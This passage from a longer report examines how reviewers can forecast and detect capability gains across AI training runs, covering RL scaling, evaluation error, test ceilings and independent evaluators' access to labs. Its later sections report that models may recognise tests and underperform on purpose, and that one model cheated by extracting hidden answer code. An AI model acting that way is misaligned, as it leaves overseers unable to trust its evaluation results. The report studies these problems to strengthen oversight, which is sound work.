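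The forecasts held up for mathematics tests and for average scores but were unreliable for coding and planning. On one coding test, the model was scoring about 35% when the S-shaped curve fitted to the mathematics run put the ceiling at 100% and the midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. Such a ceiling is an artefact of the fit. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that researchers can't reliably identify the ceiling unless a run is long enough to level off.

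Large developers have reported steady gains from RL without an obvious ceiling. Meta found that its Muse Spark model improved by roughly equal amounts per doubling of RL steps, at least on its training tasks. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to sustain the same pattern over many thousands of steps. A reviewer should probably assume equal gains per doubling for the next run in a sequence, because that is more cautious than assuming a ceiling.

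Other work supports the S-shaped curve within limits. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), removing the last 30% of the data lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6%. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the curve fit most runs but not unstable ones. For those, the researchers used the best observed score as the ceiling, which is not a forecast.

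There is less evidence for AI agents, which use tools over many steps. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a law fitted to small runs on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers used it to plan a run on a 14-billion-parameter model with four times the compute of their largest fitted run. The plan scored 4.0 to 8.4 points higher than two other ways of dividing the compute. This shows that researchers can use small runs to identify the better plan, but forecasting when an agent will acquire a dangerous skill is harder.

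Forecasts for game-playing models have covered larger increases in compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that small runs predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times the compute in two games, Starpilot and Craftax. These were not language models, and each was tested on the same game it was trained on.

### Abilities outside the training tasks

Most of these forecasts cover the tasks a model trains on, or similar ones. Reviewers often worry more about side effects, such as whether training a model on coding will also make it better at hacking.

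Cheng and colleagues used RL to train the Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Qwen's score on a tool-use test fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. On a planning test, Qwen gained about 12 points and Gemma lost about 4. An accurate forecast of the mathematics scores would not have predicted the changes on either test.

The base model helps somewhat in forecasting RL gains. Shen and colleagues studied this with chess, where they could repeat the whole training process many times. They pretrained models of different sizes on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, then trained them with RL on puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the lowest level of RL compute and 0.99 at the highest. Models trained on more games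 also improved faster. The same pattern appeared in checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

Those models all had similar later training. Loss is a weaker guide when the later training differs, as it did for GPT-4o and o3.

Test scores from before RL can also be a poor guide. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), based on more than a million GPU-hours of experiments, found that models with high scores after fine-tuning on worked solutions often did worse than expected after RL. Loss on unseen reasoning examples and the share of problems a model solved at least once in many attempts were better predictors. The experiments covered only mathematics, but if a model is about to go through RL, a reviewer has good reason to ask for that share as well as the average score.

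### Fine-tuning a weaker model as an early warning

If a model fails every problem in a test, its scores show no trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still got some warning by fine-tuning weak models on the task and finding the pretraining loss at which scores began to rise above chance. With more task data, weaker models began to succeed. They could then extend this trend back towards very little data to estimate how strong a model must be to succeed without fine-tuning.

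They described the scores with

score = floor + slope × max(E − L, 0)

where L is the model's pretraining loss and E is the loss at which the ability appears. A model with a loss above E stays at the floor. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + c

The researchers fitted the constants k, α and c to the results of many small fine-tunes.

Suppose models begin to succeed on a test at a loss of 1.80 when fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, 1.75 with 1,000 and 1.70 with 100. Each tenfold cut in data lowers the required loss, E, by 0.05, so with 10 examples, few enough to put in a prompt, E would be 1.65. A model with a loss of 1.72 would therefore fail when only prompted, and its loss would have to fall by another 0.07 before it succeeded. But the same model would already begin to succeed after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, which matters more to a reviewer who expects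 a fine-tune rather than more pretraining.

Snell and colleagues fitted their formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss.

| Test | How far ahead the forecast worked (multiple of pretraining compute) |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 |
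| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 |

Even the best of these forecasts would have fallen short of the sixfold safety buffer in compute that Anthropic once required and later dropped. The researchers contrast their results with OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which predicted performance at a thousand times more compute, but on a test where small models already had some success.

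They also tried a harder programming test, APPS. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size, so nobody could check the forecast.

The method may work less well for agents. A cyberattack requires a model to combine many skills, and a small fine-tune may not teach it to combine them. The researchers also warn that a distilled model may have different abilities from an ordinary one with the same loss.

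Chance also limits the method. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), when an ability appears in training varies with a model's random starting weights. Larger models acquired abilities more often and earlier, but each ability appeared abruptly. A forecast from a single small model could therefore be early or late by chance, so a developer would do better to use several.

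### Training towards the worst case

Forecasting the effect of later fine-tuning was especially hard for OpenAI when it prepared to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company could not control that fine-tuning or recall the weights. Testing only the released version would have been misleading, because it refused many dangerous requests but others could train it to stop.

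Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore did the harmful training themselves and kept the resulting weights private. They removed the model's refusals, then used OpenAI's RL system to make it as capable as they could in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and millions of dollars for compute, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

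The team compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its High capability threshold in both fields, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Field | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | One point better on one of OpenAI's own tests, worse on the others | Generally the strongest, but usually by a small margin |
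| Cybersecurity | No better on any test | Not compared |

SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested the worst-case biology model and found that it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't substantially advance them. These findings contributed to its decision to go ahead with the release.

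Training had very different effects in the two fields. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline. In cybersecurity, where the released model hardly ever refused, training made little difference. All the models failed every simulated network attack unless the testers gave them hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute many failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which earlier RL was already meant to correct. A model that has had extensive RL may gain little from slightly more of the same kind, but these results don't show what a different kind of training could do.

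The comparison probably understates what the rival models could do, because the team didn't retrain them. It may also understate the worst case for gpt-oss, because the training data were limited, the tools were simple and nobody tried further pretraining on dangerous material.

A favourable result also goes out of date. The comparison models all date from 2025, so the study can't show that a stronger open-weight model from 2026 is safe to release. Each such model needs its own worst-case test, and old weights may need retesting when better training methods appear. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

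They also warn that small gains can add up across a series of open releases, so testers have to compare each model with a fixed threshold as well as with existing open models.

A developer of a closed model can use the same method to prepare for its own next run. For example, it could briefly train a copy on hacking tasks before starting a large coding run on the original. The result would be a minimum estimate of what the large run might add.

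### Turning an estimate into a safety margin

These estimates can help a developer decide how far below a capability threshold to set an alert level, the score at which it must run a full assessment:

alert level = threshold − expected gain before the next test − allowance for error

Suppose the model in the table of two curves has a capability threshold of 58% on a hacking test. It now scores 47% after 20,000 GPU-hours, and the developer plans to test it again at 80,000. If each doubling of GPU-hours adds about 6.7 points, two doublings add 13.3. With an error allowance of 2 points, the alert level is 58 − 13.3 − 2 = 42.7%. The model's score is already above that level, so the developer should run a full assessment now.

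The developer could instead test again at 40,000 hours. The expected gain would fall to 6.7 points and the alert level would rise to 49.3%, so training could continue for now. The choice of curve matters as much as the interval between tests. The S-shaped curve forecasts 55.6% at 80,000 hours, or 57.6% with the error allowance, so a developer using that forecast could wait.

The starting score should come from a test with strong elicitation and no refusals. Otherwise, a developer could record a score of zero, as happened with the released gpt-oss on the biological-threat questions, and conclude that the model was far below the capability threshold.

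A developer that plans by date rather than by compute can start from v × t, the expected gain per year multiplied by the time between tests, and add a response time and an error allowance:

margin = v × (t + r) + e

Here r is the time needed to finish an assessment and put safeguards in place, and e is the allowance for error. If scores rise 14 index points a year, tests are six months apart, a response takes two months and the allowance for error is 3 points, the margin is 14 × 8/12 + 3 ≈ 12.3 points. If the margin left out the response time, the developer could learn that a model was about to cross the threshold too late to have safeguards ready.

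The weakest input is v, because it is estimated from past progress. In spring 2024, a developer might reasonably have expected 6 points a year, the pace Epoch AI gives for models without reasoning training. With the same intervals and error, the developer's margin would have been 7 points. Later that year, o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the index. The two indexes use somewhat different scales, but the margin would still have been far too small.

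More careful statistics would not have solved this problem. Epoch AI could identify the 2024 acceleration in its index, and a similar one in METR's time horizons, only after later models had appeared. For its 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to past scores and checked how well each predicted held-out scores. A developer could choose v in the same way. This would guard against a badly fitted trend, but it would not account for a training method that had not yet affected any scores.

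The developer could base the margin on the best results of post-training instead of the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the upper range of scores that models with a given amount of pretraining compute have reached after post-training, and examines how stable that boundary is over time. A margin based on this boundary would allow for a developer that is unusually good at known methods, but a boundary drawn in early 2024 would still have missed large-scale reasoning training.

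Adding the largest jump ever seen is safer, but it would set off the alert too often. An extra 15.5 points is more than a year of progress at the current pace, so a model could trigger the alert long before it came near the threshold. Developers would then run full assessments almost continuously and might start to treat the alert as routine.

A margin is therefore most useful while the developer keeps using a familiar training method. When the developer changes the method, it should test the model again, even if the old forecast puts the model well below the threshold. Fitting a new curve will take time, since Khatri and colleagues usually had to discard the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run before its scores reliably predicted the rest.

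## What do capability tests miss?

The example safety margins allow 2 or 3 points for error, but a finished model's score can be wrong by more than that. Some errors are random and shrink when testers run more tasks. Others push scores in one direction and can affect every version in a sequence, so repeating the same test doesn't remove them.

### Why a gain of 4 points is easy to miss

Suppose a model has probability p of passing each of N independent tasks. The standard error of its score, the typical size of the random error, is

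SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

With 200 tasks and p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. When testers compare two models, each score has its own standard error. The squares of independent standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 5 percentage points.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, here 9.8 points. If a new version is truly 4 points better than the previous one, a single comparison has about a 12% chance of finding a significant difference and a 21% chance of showing the new version as worse. After five such steps the true gain is 20 points, and a comparison of the first and latest versions has a 98% chance of finding a significant difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a single step, testers would need about 2,450 tasks.

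Testers can compare two models more precisely with the same 200 tasks by giving every task to both models and comparing the results task by task, which statisticians call pairing. Tasks that both models pass or both fail cancel out. If the models get different results on a share d of the N tasks, the standard error of a small difference is about √(d/N). Two unrelated models that each pass half the tasks would disagree on half of them, which gives 5 points again. Similar models disagree less often, and if they disagree on a quarter of the tasks, the standard error falls to 3.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found roughly this reduction on many tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) had already recommended paired comparisons.

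A model may also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang found that this variation is usually larger than the variation from the choice of tasks. Testers can average it out by running each task several times. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models scoring around 50% had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem or averaging repeated runs reduced this to 8 points. Doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4 points.

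The table shows the chance of detecting a real gain over the last fully assessed model, assuming 200 tasks, scores near 50% and a gain of 4 points per version.

| Versions since the full assessment | Real gain | Unpaired (error of 5 points) | Paired (3.5 points) | Paired and averaged (1.5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12% | 20% | 76% |
| 2 | 8 | 36% | 62% | over 99% |
| 3 | 12 | 67% | 92% | over 99% |
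| 4 | 16 | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5 | 20 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

The error stays about the same while the real gain grows, which is another reason to compare each version with the last fully assessed model.

Averaging results over saved checkpoints can also make small differences between training runs easier to detect. Wang compared two runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of statistical significance. Averaging each task's results over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors. But averaging would blur a sudden change between checkpoints.

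Pooling several tests works similarly. If each version gains 4 points on four independent tests of 200 tasks, the average gain has a standard error of 5/√4 = 2.5 points, and the chance of detecting one version's gain rises from 12% to 36%. But pooling, like a capability index, can hide a gain that appears on only one test.

All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose a hacking test has 200 tasks, five for each computer system, and a model passes all five if it breaks into the system and none otherwise. The test then has only 40 independent results, and the standard error of a difference is 11 points instead of 5. Testers often ignore such links. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, cites evidence that treating repeated answers to the same question as separate results can make the standard error less than a third of its correct value. *A Calibrated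 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical testing pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. At that rate, a reported error of 5 points should be about 8 to 12.5.

Even random errors can persist through a sequence. If the last fully assessed model scored 5 points too high by chance, every later comparison with that score understates the gain by 5 points. Testers can correct this by running the old model again. But repeated runs won't show whether the 200 tasks are a fair sample of the ability, because every version is tested on the same tasks.

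### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is likely to complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. The length is the time a human expert needs. METR runs a model six times on each task, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

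P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

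A model with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the time horizon whether the model can reliably do a particular dangerous task.

To estimate h, testers need both tasks that the model passes and tasks that it fails. By early 2026 METR was running short of tasks that models failed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of about 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

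METR (2026) tried to prevent this in January by expanding its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. But METR (2026) acknowledged in a March analysis of its methods that none of the tasks took longer than 30 hours, so the top of the Mythos Preview interval is an extrapolation well beyond anything the model attempted. METR also found in that analysis that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

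In November Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements again. The new set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the interval for Mythos Preview covers nearly ten months of progress.

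Over a sequence, a ceiling makes real gains look smaller and smaller. Suppose every version doubles the time horizon of the one before, and testers use only eight-hour tasks. With β = 1, the scores would be:

| Version | Time horizon (hours) | Score on eight-hour tasks | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% | – |
| 2 | 16 | 67% | 17 points |
| 3 | 32 | 80% | 13 points |
| 4 | 64 | 89% | 9 points |
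| 5 | 128 | 94% | 5 points |

A developer that required a 10-point gain over the previous version before running a full assessment would assess versions 2 and 3 but not 4 or 5, even though the horizon doubled each time. If it compared each version with the last fully assessed model instead, it would also assess version 5, but this method would soon stop triggering assessments because the score can't rise above 100%. The developer needs to add harder tasks well before then.

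### Prompts, tools and safeguards

Testers may also fail to bring out an ability the model has. In the 2025 studies already described, longer reasoning added 7 points to s1's mathematics score, and the best public set-up raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-Bench Verified by 29 points, more than seven times the size of the 4-point steps above.

Researchers often change the model and the set-up together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. When the index was introduced, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, but that result came from both a newer model and better agent software.

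A reviewer can separate the effect of new training from the effect of a new set-up by running the old model with the new set-up. Suppose the last fully assessed model originally scored 40% on a hacking test. With better tools it scores 50%, and a new version with the same tools scores 54%. The new training added only 4 of the 14 points. The other 10 show that the original assessment understated what the old model could do, and users who still have access to that model can use better tools too. The reviewer should therefore reconsider the old assessment, even if the 4-point gain alone wouldn't trigger a new one.

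METR reduces the risk of poor elicitation by trying different agent software on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. It also checks whether the model had enough computation to finish. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

Safeguards can also lower scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers, programs that block certain requests or answers, interfered with independent tests of the model. On one set of tests, Fable 5 passed 22% and GPT-5.5 passed 24%. Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, the article notes, so a score could change between tests without any further training. It also argues that testing without the classifiers wouldn't solve the problem, because the public can't use that version. Both scores are useful when reviewing a sequence of training runs. The score without safeguards should be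 compared with the capability threshold, while the score with them shows how much of the ability users can reach. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received access to both the final model and a version that OpenAI described as "railfree".

### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some may behave differently when they do. A model might be more careful than usual or perform below its ability. Fable 5.2, the strongest of the four Claude models that Kaplan compared, showed the most awareness of being tested.

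This weakens a low score much more than a high one. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is above a threshold. A model above it fails the test 5% of the time, and a model below it fails 95% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is nevertheless above the threshold is

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 1.3%

If a model above the threshold also underperformed on purpose in 30% of tests, it would fail 33.5% of the time. By the same calculation, a model that fails would then have an 8.1% chance of being above the threshold, about six times the earlier risk. The chance that a model that passes is above the threshold would fall only from 83% to 77%. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such a model would underperform on purpose.

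One check is to read the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about whether anything might make the results misleading. METR expected that extending this approach as models improved would take considerable work.

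The check depends on models doing their important reasoning in writing, which they need to do less and less. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's 50% time horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Their new estimate is rough, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour, because GPT-6 Astra succeeds at nearly every task in their set.

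Repeating a test averages out sampling error but not deliberate underperformance. If models become more aware of being tested from one version to the next, scores could stay level while the underlying ability rises. When scores level off during heavy training, a reviewer should check for this and for a ceiling in the test before concluding that progress has stopped.

### When test scores overstate real ability

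A model can also score too high by cheating. METR found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating. If a model solves 100 of 200 tasks properly and cheats on another 20, it scores 50% if the cheating counts as failure and 60% if testers miss it. That 10-point difference is larger than two real steps of 4 points each, so a change in cheating between versions could look like a large gain or hide a loss.

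Capability scores can also be a poor guide to ordinary work, even when they are accurate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. Epoch AI chose both the tasks and the standard, so the gap may be a different size in other workplaces. But a reviewer shouldn't assume that two models with equal index scores are equally useful to someone who wants to do harm.

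METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgement, and RL is harder to apply when a computer can't check the answer.

Company data show that results vary widely even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from internal figures that models reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths projected from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

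The true gap is probably smaller. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would leave a gap of only about three- or fourfold. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so the adjusted figure is less certain than a direct measurement.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that METR's tasks are so artificial that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. A computer scores every task, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these limits and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. The objection matters more for some capability thresholds than for others. METR's original tasks hardly measured the judgement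 needed to choose a promising research direction, but a hacking test can be much closer to real hacking because a break-in either works or doesn't.

A reviewer can't apply a fixed discount to benchmark scores. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate on OpenAI's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for those that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that take four to eight hours. A discount that was right in March could have been far too large by October.

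### What low and high scores can establish

Once testers have ruled out cheating, a high score shows that the model can do the tasks in the test. That is enough to justify a full assessment or early safeguards. But a high score doesn't show that the model could carry out a whole attack or research project, which may involve obstacles the test left out.

A low score shows only that the model failed these tasks with this set-up. To conclude that the model is below a threshold, a reviewer has to allow for everything that could have lowered the score. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test of 200 tasks with a threshold of 50%. Sampling error could account for about 6 points (1.96 × the standard error of 3.2), and better tools might add 10. The model still seems to be below the threshold, at 46%. But if each new version adds 4 points, the next one could reach it. These allowances don't cover deliberate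 underperformance, which takes separate evidence to rule out.

A model that scores zero may still be dangerous. If it fails all 200 tasks, its true success rate could be as high as about 1.5%, the upper end of a 95% interval. If an attacker can try 100 times and recognise a success, a 1.5% chance per attempt gives a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.985^100). For abilities where an attacker can fail repeatedly with little consequence, such as some kinds of hacking, testers therefore need to run each task many times.

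A low score, combined with a trend, can also support a conclusion about later versions. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used past improvement to judge the risks of further development over the next six months, assuming progress didn't break sharply from the trend. A reviewer who relies on such a forecast has to check that assumption at each new version.

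## How can an outside reviewer know which runs took place?

An outside reviewer mostly has to rely on the developer to say which runs took place. Neither the EU's rules nor the Californian and New York laws require a developer to publish a list of its training runs, and companies usually report results only for the models they release. Evaluators working inside a company can see much more. Technical checks can confirm a good deal about declared runs, but they are poor at finding small undeclared ones.

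### What a record of each run would contain

A reviewer needs to know how large each run was and how it connects to the others. The easiest way to show these connections is to give every checkpoint a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, so a developer can share it without revealing the model.

| Part of the record | What the developer would write down | What outsiders can see now |
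|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Hash of the checkpoint the run began from | Usually nothing. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which base model o1 came from |
| Data | Sources, amounts and any teacher models | A public summary in the EU, with more detail for the AI Office on request |
| Compute | FLOP, chip-hours and how the developer estimated them | A cumulative estimate, sent to the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP |
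| Method | Type of training, main settings, RL tasks and graders | An outline in some company reports, and documentation for the AI Office on request |
| Test results | Scores, the exact checkpoint tested, tools and prompts | System cards for released models, and periodic reports on risk |
| Where the weights went | Hash of the result, later runs, internal uses and release | Release dates, but little about internal use |

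The first and last rows matter most for reconstructing a sequence of runs, and outsiders know least about them. Suppose a developer lists three runs. The first produced checkpoint A, the second turned A into B, and the third started from C. Some unlisted run must have produced C, so the reviewer knows to ask about it. A missing final run leaves no such gap, but the reviewer can detect it by comparing the hash of the model now in use with the last hash on the list.

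These checks catch careless omissions, but a dishonest developer could claim that the third run started from B. To test that claim, an inspector could take two checkpoints saved close together, repeat the training between them with the declared data, and see whether the result nearly matches the later checkpoint. The match won't be exact, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. But a hidden run that taught the model a new skill should leave a change in the weights that training on the declared data can't reproduce.

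### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR's 2026 study of Anthropic is the best public evidence of what an outsider can learn with good access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

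According to METR's summary, quoted by thezvi, the data it could examine included benchmark scores for internal models, training compute in many areas, and the history of improvements in pretraining and RL. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. The summary doesn't mention a complete list of training runs, and Anthropic redacted the more detailed description of the data.

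METR revealed some runs that outsiders hadn't known about. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. A reviewer of the sequence would first need to find out whether Model 4 started from Model 3's weights or from a new pretraining run, which the codenames and dates don't show.

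METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. On Anthropic's capability index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

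Knowing about the internal models changed the result. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the company hadn't released. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it came from only a few models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in capabilities. Anthropic's training compute may still have grown a great deal. If it had quadrupled in each of two years, for example, its growth rate would have stayed the same while capabilities improved faster. A reviewer who had only a perfect record of each run's compute would therefore have missed the change. Tadepalli thinks growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments, which is separate from training compute,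 explains much of the acceleration.

### The evidence that readers can't see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, among other material.

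Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for algorithms and training recipes, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a list of hashes, dates and rough compute figures, although competitors could learn something from those too.

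thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published one. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Readers have an independent judgement to go on, which is worth more than a company's own account, but they can't test it for themselves.

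METR isn't fully independent either. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Access to unredacted documents still made a difference. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning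 threshold.

### Evaluators who stay

A study can't cover training runs that start after it ends. METR has begun to move away from reviewing one model at a time. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it planned periodic assessments of each company as a whole, which would let a reviewer ask for everything that had changed since the last visit. A month earlier, Anthropic had argued that its assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Relying on that argument requires someone to check whether each new model is within that scope.

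Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company continuously, could know which runs took place. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor important measures. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work had started by November. McCandlish says that METR's study was separate from Anthropic's embedded programme and began well before it.

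With that access, an evaluator could look at the software that assigns chips to jobs and ask the engineers what an unfamiliar job was for. But companies can easily get the details of this access wrong. For example, an evaluator who sees only a list prepared by the safety team will miss any run that team doesn't know about.

OpenAI has promised to admit embedded evaluators in at least some form, but has so far given outsiders a more limited role. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside the company looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, but they did not audit its training runs. They found weaknesses in the version of the monitoring system in use up to 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

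Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Advocating these steps does not give evaluators a legal right of access, so a company could still refuse to answer an evaluator's questions about a particular run unless its agreement with the evaluator prevents this.

### Would Anthropic's three measures reveal small runs?

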